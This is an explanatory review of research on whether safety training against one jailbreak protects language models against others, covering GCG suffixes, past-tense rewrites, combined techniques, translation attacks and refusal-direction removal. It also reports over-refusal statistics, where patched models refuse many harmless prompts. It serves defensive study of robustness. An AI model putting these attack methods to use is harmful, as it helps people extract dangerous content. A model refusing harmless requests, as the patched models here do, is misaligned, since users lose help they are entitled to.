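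The same combination succeeded on only 69 per cent of requests to GPT-4. The two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the role-play training weakened Claude. Testing that would have required attacking Claude with the combination before and after the training.

Combining attacks can also defeat a model that resists each of them separately. When Wei and colleagues used three simple techniques on Claude one at a time, the techniques succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests. All three together succeeded on 21, including at least four on which no single technique had worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence and attributes it to mismatched generalisation, since a combination can fall outside the safety training even when each part falls within it.

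A model can also gain weaknesses without being patched. Requests written in a standard text encoding succeeded 3 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't decode them, and 34 per cent of the time against the more capable GPT-4. A new version of a model usually has both new abilities and new patches, so a weakness that first appears in it may come from either.

Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly because they had no access to the training of the commercial models they tested. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for these failures are poorly understood.

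### Transfer in classifiers of many sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured transfer more directly by attacking the same models at each stage of adversarial training. They used open models from the Pythia family, which was built for research and trained on public data, and from the more capable Qwen2.5 family. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer with one that chooses between two labels. The classifiers they adversarially trained ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters for Pythia and from 0.5 to 7 billion for Qwen2.5.

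Pythia's six tasks were detecting spam, judging whether film reviews were positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords matched, and finding the longer of two words. Qwen2.5 did only the spam and harmlessness tasks. An attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify an example it had previously got right.

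In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool, favouring recent attacks and those that did the most damage. The attack was GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a damaging suffix. They strengthened it from 8 to 64 search steps during training. The smallest models had 60 rounds and the largest had five, so that models of different sizes used similar amounts of computing power.

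On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90 per cent to below 20 within five rounds of training, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary examples. The protection held when Howe and colleagues doubled the number of search steps to 128. They then tried four larger changes.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | BEAST, a weaker suffix attack | Models of every size gained protection |
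| Random suffixes | GCG suffixes | Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%; larger models gained less |
| GCG suffixes | GCG text inserted 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection; smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG suffixes | GCG text at the start | No size reliably gained protection |

Moving the nonsense text from the end of the input to the beginning removed most of the benefit of training, even though the attack used the same search method. The models may have partly learned to ignore the end of an input, which would help against any suffix but not against a prefix. Howe and colleagues ran the prefix test only once per model because it required a lot of compute, but they found a similar pattern on other tasks.

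The results for text near the end also depended on the task. In a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, protection transferred when the task was detecting spam, but not when it was judging harmlessness, which is much harder.

Size did not help in every case. Larger models improved less from training on random suffixes. Howe and colleagues suspect that crude examples are enough to help a small model that almost always fails, whereas a larger model needs more sophisticated ones to improve further. With BEAST, size did not affect how well protection transferred.

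Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) suggests that larger models should show less negative transfer if scarce capacity causes it. These experiments come close to testing that prediction, but Howe and colleagues describe no case in which adversarial training left a model easier to attack. They did not set out to look for such cases, and they present most of the transfer results as graphs of how quickly protection improved. The experiments do show that model size can affect how far the benefit of adversarial training spreads.

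### Does defence keep pace with attack?

Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power that each side needs. Let D be the amount spent on adversarial training, and A the amount an attacker must then spend on an input to reach a 2 per cent success rate. If the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, then

$$A = c\,D^{k}$$

where c is a constant and k is the slope of the line. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's spending doubled the attacker's cost. The slope was below 1 for every size of model. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training would raise the attacker's cost by only 41 per cent, and the defender would have to quadruple the training to double it.

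The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a method or a position in the text that the training had not included. But the slope measures how the attacker's effort grows relative to the defender's, not which is larger. The defender trains a model once, while the attacker must repeat the attack for each input.

Larger models also gained more from adversarial training. If that trend continues, Howe and colleagues argue, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They extrapolate from a few suffix attacks on classifiers. A chatbot jailbreak has to make a long answer harmful, and harm is harder to define than a wrong label. They also attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 and found the larger ones more robust, but they did not adversarially train them. Their results apply most directly to the classifiers that developers use as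 filters.

### A chat model trained on suffixes

An earlier experiment tested a hardened chat model on attacks that were much less alike. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark of harmful requests and a training method called R2D2, a practical version of min-max adversarial training. They kept a pool of 180 harmful requests with suffixes. At each of 500 training steps, they picked eight, improved the suffixes with five steps of GCG, and trained the model to make the harmful response less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. They mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

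The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which other developers built from the same base model with much the same code but without R2D2. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 200 standard requests. The last column gives the defence success rate that Xu and colleagues use, which is the fall in the attack success rate divided by the original rate.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 model | Relative fall (%) |
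|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 83.0 | 1.0 | 99 |
| GCG suffixes, used in training | 90.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 83.4 | 5.2 | 94 |
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved jailbreaks) | 97.5 | 10.5 | 89 |
| Stochastic few-shot (requests generated from examples) | 77.0 | 47.0 | 39 |
| Persuasion | 31.1 | 20.7 | 33 |
| TAP prompts developed on another model | 88.4 | 66.8 | 24 |
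| PAIR (repeated rewriting by another model) | 70.0 | 57.5 | 18 |
| TAP (a branching version of PAIR) | 83.0 | 76.5 | 8 |

R2D2 gave some protection against every attack here, though almost none against TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to use several different kinds of attack.

An average across attacks would hide this. Attacks on R2D2 had the third-lowest average success rate among the open models in the study, but seven of the 16 attacks in that average search for damaging strings of tokens much as GCG does. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had given more conventional safety training, showed almost the opposite pattern. GCG succeeded on 34.5 per cent of the standard requests and TAP on only 5.5 per cent, so which of the two models is more robust depends on the attack.

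Zephyr is a poor starting point for detecting negative transfer because it had very little protection to lose. Its developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful output, and it complied with 83 per cent of direct requests. Some of the gains in the table may also come from teaching the model to refuse at all, which ordinary safety training would have done. A fairer test of whether adversarial training spreads or damages protection would start from a model that already refused harmful requests.

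Mazeika and colleagues report that R2D2 improved robustness against every attack, which is true for their full set of requests. On the 100 requests for copyrighted text, however, the success rate rose from 9 to 12 per cent for TAP and from 9.6 to 11.6 per cent for persuasion. These increases amount to two or three requests in a hundred, so they may well be due to chance.

### Refusals that missed the past tense

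Safety training can also fail to transfer between requests that a person would consider almost identical. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They allowed up to 20 rewrites per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The success rate rose from 1 per cent with direct requests to 88 per cent against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and from 0 to 53 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single rewrite worked against GPT-4o 57 per cent of the time.

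The attack had its highest success rate, 98 per cent, on the R2D2 model. That is a serious gap in the model's protection, but nobody tested Zephyr in the same way, so the result doesn't show that R2D2 training caused the gap.

A comparison between two OpenAI models looks still more like negative transfer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested GCG suffixes that had been optimised on an older open model for an earlier benchmark. The suffixes succeeded on 47 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 per cent of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Rewriting the requests in the past tense succeeded on 47 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65 per cent for GPT-4o. The same model judged all the answers. But GPT-4o also had different abilities, and OpenAI had changed much more than its resistance to suffixes. The result is consistent with negative transfer, with greater ability to answer the rewritten questions,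 or with a different mix of safety data.

Future-tense rewrites were less effective, at 61 per cent for GPT-4o and 5 per cent for Claude, perhaps because the safety data contained more requests about the future or hypothetical events, or because models treat questions about the past as harmless history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite evidence that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in two languages, but have to represent different tenses differently. If so, whether two prompts count as similar depends on how the model represents them internally, which a developer can't judge just by reading them.

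OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did little better by the same count, with attack success rates of 84 per cent for o1-mini and 78 per cent for o1-preview. However, their answers were often less detailed and so less useful to an attacker. The filters in front of these models blocked 78 per cent of direct requests on average but only 27 per cent of past-tense rewrites.

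Andriushchenko and Flammarion easily closed the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired with refusals and mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested the model on the other 50 and measured over-refusal with harmless requests on similar topics.

| Refusals in the training data (%) | Past-tense success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
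| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

The patch also worked on harmful requests that were not in its training data, so the model had learned more than to refuse specific questions. However, the patch also caused a steep rise in over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not rerun other attack families on the patched models, so this experiment does not show whether the patch made them more or less vulnerable to other attacks.

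### Side effects of narrower repairs

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to close the same gap with less disruption. They looked for attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that were involved when past-tense attacks succeeded but not when they failed. Switching these heads off in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the attack's success rate only from 42 to 29 per cent, so other parts of the model must also have contributed. They therefore trained a set of multipliers to rescale the heads' output, fine-tuned the model to refuse with the multipliers in place, and then removed them. This was meant to teach the model to refuse without depending on the vulnerable heads.

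This lowered the success rate to 8 per cent. Park and colleagues also made separate patches against GCG suffixes and against LogiBreak, which restates requests in formal logic. After each patch, they measured how often the model refused openly toxic prompts (higher is better) and harmless prompts that look suspicious (lower is better). The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in per cent. RepBend is an earlier method that alters a model's internal representations.

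| Target of patch | Method | Target's success rate | Toxic prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 88.5 | 28.9 |
| Past tense | Ordinary fine-tuning | 42 → 3 | 91.9 | 80.3 |
| Past tense | ASGuard | 42 → 8 | 96.4 | 66.8 |
| GCG suffixes | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15 → 2 | 66.1 | 2.3 |
| GCG suffixes | ASGuard | 15 → 1 | 96.7 | 59.5 |
| LogiBreak | Ordinary fine-tuning | 30 → 0 | 59.3 | 1.6 |
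| LogiBreak | RepBend | 30 → 13 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| LogiBreak | ASGuard | 30 → 13 | 97.1 | 64.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning against GCG nearly eliminated the attack, but the share of toxic prompts the model failed to refuse rose from 11.5 to 33.9 per cent. That share was 40.7 per cent after fine-tuning against LogiBreak. In both cases the model also almost entirely stopped refusing harmless prompts, so it had become less likely to refuse anything that didn't look like the attack. It may have learned to treat nonsense suffixes or logical notation as the sign of a harmful request, or the ordinary conversations that made up 70 per cent of the training data may have weakened its refusals in general. Training a copy of the model on those conversations alone would help distinguish these explanations.

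The RepBend model refused fewer toxic prompts and more harmless ones, so it had become worse at telling them apart. A general change in willingness to refuse cannot explain this result, because it would have moved both refusal rates in the same direction.

The past-tense patches were less damaging. Park and colleagues applied nine methods to four models, producing 36 patches. All 36 lowered the success rate of past-tense attacks. Refusal of toxic prompts rose in 24 cases, stayed the same in one and fell by less than 5 points in 11. Over-refusal rose in 30 cases. One patch on Gemma 2 9B reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 72.2 to 43.1 per cent.

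Park and colleagues' best evidence of positive transfer comes from testing the ASGuard version of Llama on attacks outside its training. GCG succeeded 1 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on the original model, and LogiBreak succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 30. These rates are almost as low as with patches aimed at each attack. But over-refusal complicates the result. Although Park and colleagues describe their method as surgical, it raised over-refusal from 12.9 to 70.5 per cent on Qwen2.5 and more than doubled it on Llama. A model that refuses two-thirds of suspicious-looking harmless prompts will also refuse many unfamiliar attacks, even if it is no better at recognising harm.

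The combined score for safety and usefulness can hide how often a model refuses harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5, ASGuard scored 58.8 and one version of ordinary fine-tuning scored 58.7, although the fine-tuned model refused 98.5 per cent of the harmless prompts.

### How far does protection reach?

Protection generally weakens as attacks become less like those in training, but how similar two attacks look doesn't reliably predict whether protection will transfer. Hand-written jailbreaks look nothing like GCG suffixes, yet R2D2 stopped nearly all of them. It may have learned to recognise a plainly worded harmful request regardless of the surrounding text. Many hand-written jailbreaks leave the request in plain words, as suffixes do, whereas PAIR, TAP and past-tense rewriting change it. This doesn't explain Howe and colleagues' prefix result, where protection failed to transfer even though the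 original text was intact. What a model learns from a patch probably depends on the task as well as the attack.

In these experiments, patching one attack more often gave little or no protection against others than made the model more vulnerable to them (negative transfer), as Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation would predict. The most regular side effect of the past-tense repairs was over-refusal. However, most of the experiments could not have revealed much negative transfer, either because the original model had little protection to lose or because nobody retested other attacks after the patch. Park and colleagues patched a model that already refused most toxic prompts, then measured those refusals again. Three patches reduced them by 20 to 29 points.

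## Does training on a wider range of attacks protect against new ones?

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from their tests of R2D2 that adversarial training may need several different kinds of attack. Researchers have since tried two ways to prepare models for unseen attacks. Some train models on a much wider range of attacks. Others use no list of attacks and instead disturb the model's internal activations during training, hoping to imitate the effects of unknown jailbreaks. Both approaches have often protected models against attacks left out of training, but a 2026 test found a type of attack that still succeeded most of the time against several hardened models.

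### Do new jailbreaks reuse old parts?

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine techniques from earlier ones. They call these techniques skills. One skill, presenting a harmful request as academic work, appears in two otherwise different attack methods.

As they explain on the *Adversarial Déjà Vu* project page, they began with 32 papers on jailbreaks from November 2022 to November 2024. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from the attacks in these papers. Many of the skills overlapped, so the researchers compressed them with sparse dictionary learning. In its usual form, this method represents each item as a vector s and looks for a small set of building blocks, d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub> and so on, such that

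$$s \approx \sum_k a_k d_k,\quad\text{with most of the weights } a_k \text{ equal to zero}$$

The dictionary contained about 397 building blocks, called primitives, or roughly one for every 35 skills used to build it. A language model then wrote a readable description of each primitive.

To test whether old skills explain new attacks, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct the skills in later ones. Each later skill needed only about five to seven primitives. As they added more attacks to the dictionary, its ability to explain later skills improved and then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that new attacks are becoming less novel.

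Dabas and colleagues then used the dictionary in a training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), which rewrites harmful requests using combinations of primitives and trains the model to resist the rewritten versions. They report that this substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, and kept over-refusal low. Covering more skills helped more than adding more examples, and resisting complex attacks required training on combinations of more skills.

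The two trained models were Zephyr 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama results are more informative because Zephyr had little safety training to begin with. One of the trained models resisted most attack families better than o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and over-refused at a similar rate.

### Does describing an attack predict protection from it?

The dictionary shows that later attacks can be described in terms of earlier ones. But a model trained on the earlier attacks won't necessarily resist the later ones, because two attacks can fit the same description and affect the model differently. Howe and colleagues' classifiers, for example, learned to resist nonsense text at the end of an input but not at the beginning, and a dictionary of skills might well have a single entry for both.

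The time test also covered only about three months of attacks, and the people who wrote them had probably read many of the earlier papers. A useful control would be to reconstruct ordinary harmless prompts from the same dictionary. If five to seven primitives described those equally well, the good fit would come from the dictionary's flexibility rather than any similarity between old and new jailbreaks.

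Even if every new attack combines old skills, the combination can be new to the model. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397, so training can include only a tiny fraction of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives an example from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One technique used alone obtained harmful output in one of seven categories of harm, while the best pair of techniques did so in five. Adding a third technique to that pair made no difference.

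The experiment used only 70 prompts and one model. The researchers describe the model as defended against each technique separately, but their comparison includes only one of the three on its own. They suggest, but did not directly test, that handling several demands at once leaves the model with less capacity to judge safety. Still, the result agrees with Wei and colleagues' tests of combined techniques on Claude.

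The ASCoT experiment is better evidence than the dictionary because it measures how a trained model responds, and the model's training includes combinations. The result suggests that a broad patch also helps against attacks it didn't cover, which is some evidence against the conservation claim.

OpenAI has tried broad training on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by their automated attacker, GPT-Red, but held out several groups for testing: the stronger half of one set of attacks, one dataset from each type of task, and all coding-agent tasks. During training, the share of held-out attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50 per cent in every group and reached 89 per cent in one.

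These were prompt injections, and GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks. GPT-Red also wrote the strongest held-out attacks, so they may resemble the training attacks in ways that human-written attacks would not. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the attacks in a set written by people in a 2025 competition, which is a more independent check.

### Hardening a model without a list of attacks

Latent adversarial training replaces the search for jailbreak prompts with a search for damaging changes to the model's activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version, in which the simulated attacker tries to produce a particular harmful response. In simplified form, the model's parameters θ solve

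$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}),\,\tilde y\big),\qquad \delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here f is the part of the model that turns a harmful request x into activations, and g is the part that turns activations into a response. The loss ℒ is low when the model is likely to give the stated response. As before, y is the harmful response and ỹ is the safe one.

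Training starts with a search for the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the harmful response most likely. Sheshadri and colleagues allow changes only at the prompt's token positions, in four layers spread through the network. With the change still in place, they adjust the parameters to make the safe response more likely. To keep the model useful, they also train it on ordinary conversations or penalise it for answering them differently than before.

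The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama 3 8B. Ordinary refusal training used harmful requests without disturbances. Training for the hardened model disturbed both its activations and the vectors for the prompt's tokens, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of disturbing the activations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
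| None (direct request) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (optimised tokens) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG suffixes | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Ordinary refusal training made PAIR more successful, but training with the disturbances brought its success rate below the original level. The true success rates may all be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic judge counted as successful had failed. They also found ways to jailbreak the hardened model by hand.

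Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) makes a more specific guess about what jailbreaks do inside a model. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, start from an earlier discovery that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. They estimate this direction, the refusal feature, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If r is the result scaled to length 1 and h is the model's activations for a request, then removing the feature gives

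$$h' = h-(r\cdot h)\,r$$

For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The model keeps everything else it has computed about the request but loses this one signal of harm.

During training, Yu and colleagues removed the feature from the model's activations on some of the harmful requests and trained the model to refuse them. They left harmless requests unaltered and trained the model to answer them. Because training changes the activations, they recalculated the feature every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Removing the feature requires no search for a damaging change, so the method used about a tenth as much computation as latent adversarial training. After training, the model runs with the feature in place.

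The table gives their results for Mistral 7B, again in per cent. The refusal-trained model used the same data as the ReFAT model.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 41.1 | 13.5 | 5.8 |
| GCG suffixes | 63.5 | 57.5 | 16.6 |
| PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 21.8 |
| AutoDAN | 77.4 | 50.1 | 28.5 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 72.9 | 15.3 | 6.5 |
| Removing the refusal feature directly | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |

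Most of the improvement against hand-written jailbreaks came from ordinary refusal training, but nearly all the improvement against GCG came from removing the feature. ReFAT also reduced the success of every attack on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Its training data included none of the prompt attacks, so its protection clearly transferred to attacks it wasn't trained on.

This test is less demanding than it looks, because Yu and colleagues had already found that these four kinds of prompt attack suppress the refusal feature, and they designed the training to counter that effect. Some GCG prompts still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama, often by leading it to answer in another language or in very colloquial English. The harmless requests used to define the feature were unlike those prompts, and Yu and colleagues recommend using a more varied set of harmless requests.

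*Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, describes a method that simulates jailbroken activations without examples of any jailbreak. It starts with activations from harmful requests that the model refuses. An inner step finds directions in which these activations can vary, without labelled examples, and pushes the activations along them to simulate jailbroken states. An outer step trains a small steering mechanism to move those states back towards refusal while leaving activations from harmless requests alone. The mechanism then corrects activations while the model is in use.

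Attack success rates were mostly below 5 per cent across three models and six well-known families of jailbreak. As training continued, the simulated states covered more of the activation space that real jailbreaks occupy, which may explain why protection grew.

### An attack that got past most hardened models

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested several hardened models with prompts from a diffusion language model. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, not only at the end, so it can generate varied requests to fit a given answer. The table gives attack success rates (%) for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, so higher is better.

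| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Mixed attacks (MixAT) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
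| Diffusion prompts with continuous training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Latent adversarial training eliminated attacks based on random variations, but this protection barely transferred to the diffusion prompts, whose success rate fell only from 98 to 94 per cent.

Hu and colleagues blame the training data, because existing methods search thoroughly around each harmful request in a small dataset but miss many natural ways of asking for the same thing, such as using the past tense. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective for each, and applied continuous adversarial training to those. This cut the success rate of diffusion prompts to 32 per cent. On Qwen2.5 14B, it cut the success rate from 99 to 14 per cent.

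The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted 78 per cent of diffusion attacks, compared with 39 per cent for the 16 least effective and 46 per cent for a single effective prompt. This agrees with Dabas and colleagues' finding that coverage matters more than quantity. But coverage alone was not enough, since the model trained only on diffusion prompts still failed against random variations 88 per cent of the time.

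Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts in place of real ones. If the loss never exceeds M, and the generator's prompts differ from real ones by an average of ε on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average loss on the two differs by at most 2Mε. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, for example, that is 0.1. Because the bound is on average loss, it doesn't cover the worst prompt.

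These results show that developers can largely fix a weakness once they know about it, but not that the same training would fix the next one. The new method was trained on diffusion prompts and then tested on diffusion prompts for different requests. Older methods resisted the attacks left out of its training about as well as it did.

Over-refusal is harder to assess. All the hardened models in the table answered fewer harmless requests than the original model. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, report that ReFAT left Llama's compliance on the same benchmark, XSTest, almost unchanged, at 97.6 per cent compared with 97.2 before. But they included XSTest examples in the training data, and the two papers clearly measure compliance differently. For Llama after latent adversarial training, Yu and colleagues report 98.0 per cent and Hu and colleagues report 44.4. Until someone scores these methods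 the same way, it will be unclear how much of their protection comes from refusing more.

### Do jailbreaks share one internal mechanism?

A patch is more likely to protect against unknown jailbreaks if all jailbreaks work the same way inside the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports evidence that they do. For each type of jailbreak, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery calculated a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations when a harmful request is put in that form. In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Subtracting one type's vector also blocked other types of jailbreak, including dissimilar ones, better than subtracting a random vector did.

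The vectors mostly pointed away from the direction that represents harmfulness, but removing this direction from them reduced their similarity only slightly, so they must have something else in common too. There was also no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak suppressed harmfulness and how well it worked.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They took four kinds of successful jailbreaks and reset the refusal feature to its average level for the same requests without the jailbreak. This stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, which is good evidence that suppressing the feature helps them succeed. However, restoring a strong refusal signal might also stop an attack that works mainly in some other way.

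Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, conclude instead that different attacks exploit different features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. The probes were at least 70 per cent accurate on five models when tested on types of attack they had been trained on. When the researchers left one of the ten most successful types out of the training data, accuracy on that type was usually much lower and often below chance, though Ministral 8B was an exception. Kirch and colleagues accept that a universal feature could exist that their probes failed to detect.

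These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measure different things. Jailbreak vectors show how a jailbreak changes the model's activations, while the probes are trained to separate jailbreaks that work from ones that don't. Success rates also varied greatly between attack types, so a probe could predict success by recognising the type, which wouldn't help with a type it had never seen.

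The similarity scores are consistent with both views. Squaring the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. A cosine of 0.49 corresponds to 24 per cent and one of 0.66 to 44 per cent, so a typical pair of jailbreak vectors could have a substantial common component even though most of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

If most jailbreaks must suppress the same signal to work, a patch that teaches the model to refuse without that signal should protect against many attacks, including new ones. If each type of jailbreak instead depends on its own features, a patch should protect mainly against the type it targets, and developers will have to keep finding new attacks and responding quickly. Neither view by itself implies that patching one type of attack would make the model more vulnerable to others.

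ReFAT's results fit the first view, and the failure of latent adversarial training against diffusion prompts fits the second. But that training may have failed because it hadn't hardened the common signal enough. Hu and colleagues did not test ReFAT. Doing so would help settle the question, as would measuring whether diffusion prompts suppress the refusal feature.

A shared mechanism could also help attackers who can edit the model. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied this in Llama 2 7B, using an earlier, untargeted form of latent adversarial training. In the hardened model, two directions accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54 per cent in the standard model.

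Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction and sent each model 520 harmful requests. The model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9 per cent of them and the standard model 20.4 per cent. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, although Abbas and colleagues describe the model with latent adversarial training as more vulnerable. A third model, trained with disturbances to the vectors for the prompt's tokens, refused 38.1 per cent, which is clearly better than either.

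## Has a patch made a model worse on inputs it did not cover?

Patching an image classifier against one attack has sometimes made it much weaker against another. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, training on bent images removed most of a model's resistance to ℓ<sub>∞</sub> attacks. There is less evidence that this happens in language models.

### Cases where another attack became easier

One of the clearest cases is *CHASE*, in which Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite harmful requests. They showed it no jailbreaks, so it had to discover by trial and error which rewrites worked. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the successful rewrites and tested it on five attack families left out of training. They scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing harmful answers. The average score fell by 43.2 per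 cent, but on one of the two sets of requests, translation into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic worked better as an attack than it had before the training.

*David vs. Goliath* (2026) tested a version of the same Llama model that other researchers had hardened against prompt injection. A different attack, in which one AI agent tries to get another to misuse its tools, succeeded more than three times as often on the hardened version.

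The table adds three results from experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues and by Park and colleagues.

| Change to the model | What became easier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training (Sheshadri and colleagues) | PAIR attack | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| Fine-tuning against GCG suffixes (Park and colleagues) | Openly toxic prompts | 11.5% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning against LogiBreak (Park and colleagues) | Openly toxic prompts | 11.5% | 40.7% |
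| Training on discovered rewrites (Markasserithodi and colleagues) | Translated requests | 0.040 (score) | 0.115 (score) |
| Hardening against prompt injection (*David vs. Goliath*) | Attack by another agent | 11.5% | 39.2% |

All five cases involve Llama models with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in other models, especially the much larger ones that companies now deploy.

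The PAIR result is the weakest, because the rise is only 5.4 points and the automatic judge was unreliable. Park and colleagues' two results are large, but they reflect a general drop in how often the models refused.

The translation result looks more like a localized weakness, since the patched model resisted the other attacks better. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute it to a slight weakening of safety across languages during fine-tuning. They also say that answers at this level contain negligible useful detail, but the mean score of 0.115 doesn't establish that, because it could come from many slightly harmful answers or from about one fully harmful answer in nine.

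Two facts complicate the prompt-injection case. The defence relies on developers putting untrusted text in a separate input channel, and the testers left that channel out. Also, when the attacker had no adversarial instructions or training, the hardened model carried out 20.0 per cent of the forbidden tasks, compared with 0.4 per cent for the original. This suggests that the hardening weakened the model's refusals in general. The researchers say further tests are needed to show whether this is a systematic problem or specific to one training recipe.

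Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) found that across 30 open models, better safety judgement went with greater susceptibility to one attack, with a correlation of 0.80. The models with better judgement also tended to be newer and larger, so general ability could explain part of the correlation. When the researchers trained four models to have worse judgement, the attack's success rate fell by 57 percentage points in one model but by only 1 to 3 in the others.

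### What happened to privacy and bias

A patch can also damage behaviour that has nothing to do with jailbreaks. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil?*, compared 14 publicly released models with the models they were made from. Between them, the developers of the 14 had used 12 defence methods, each aimed at one kind of risk:

- **Safety (five models):** training on human preferences, or "unlearning", which tries to remove harmful knowledge or behaviour.
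- **Fairness (four models):** editing the parts of the model that produce gender stereotypes, or training on gender-balanced examples.
- **Privacy (five models):** unlearning particular information, or adding noise during training so that no single record has much influence.

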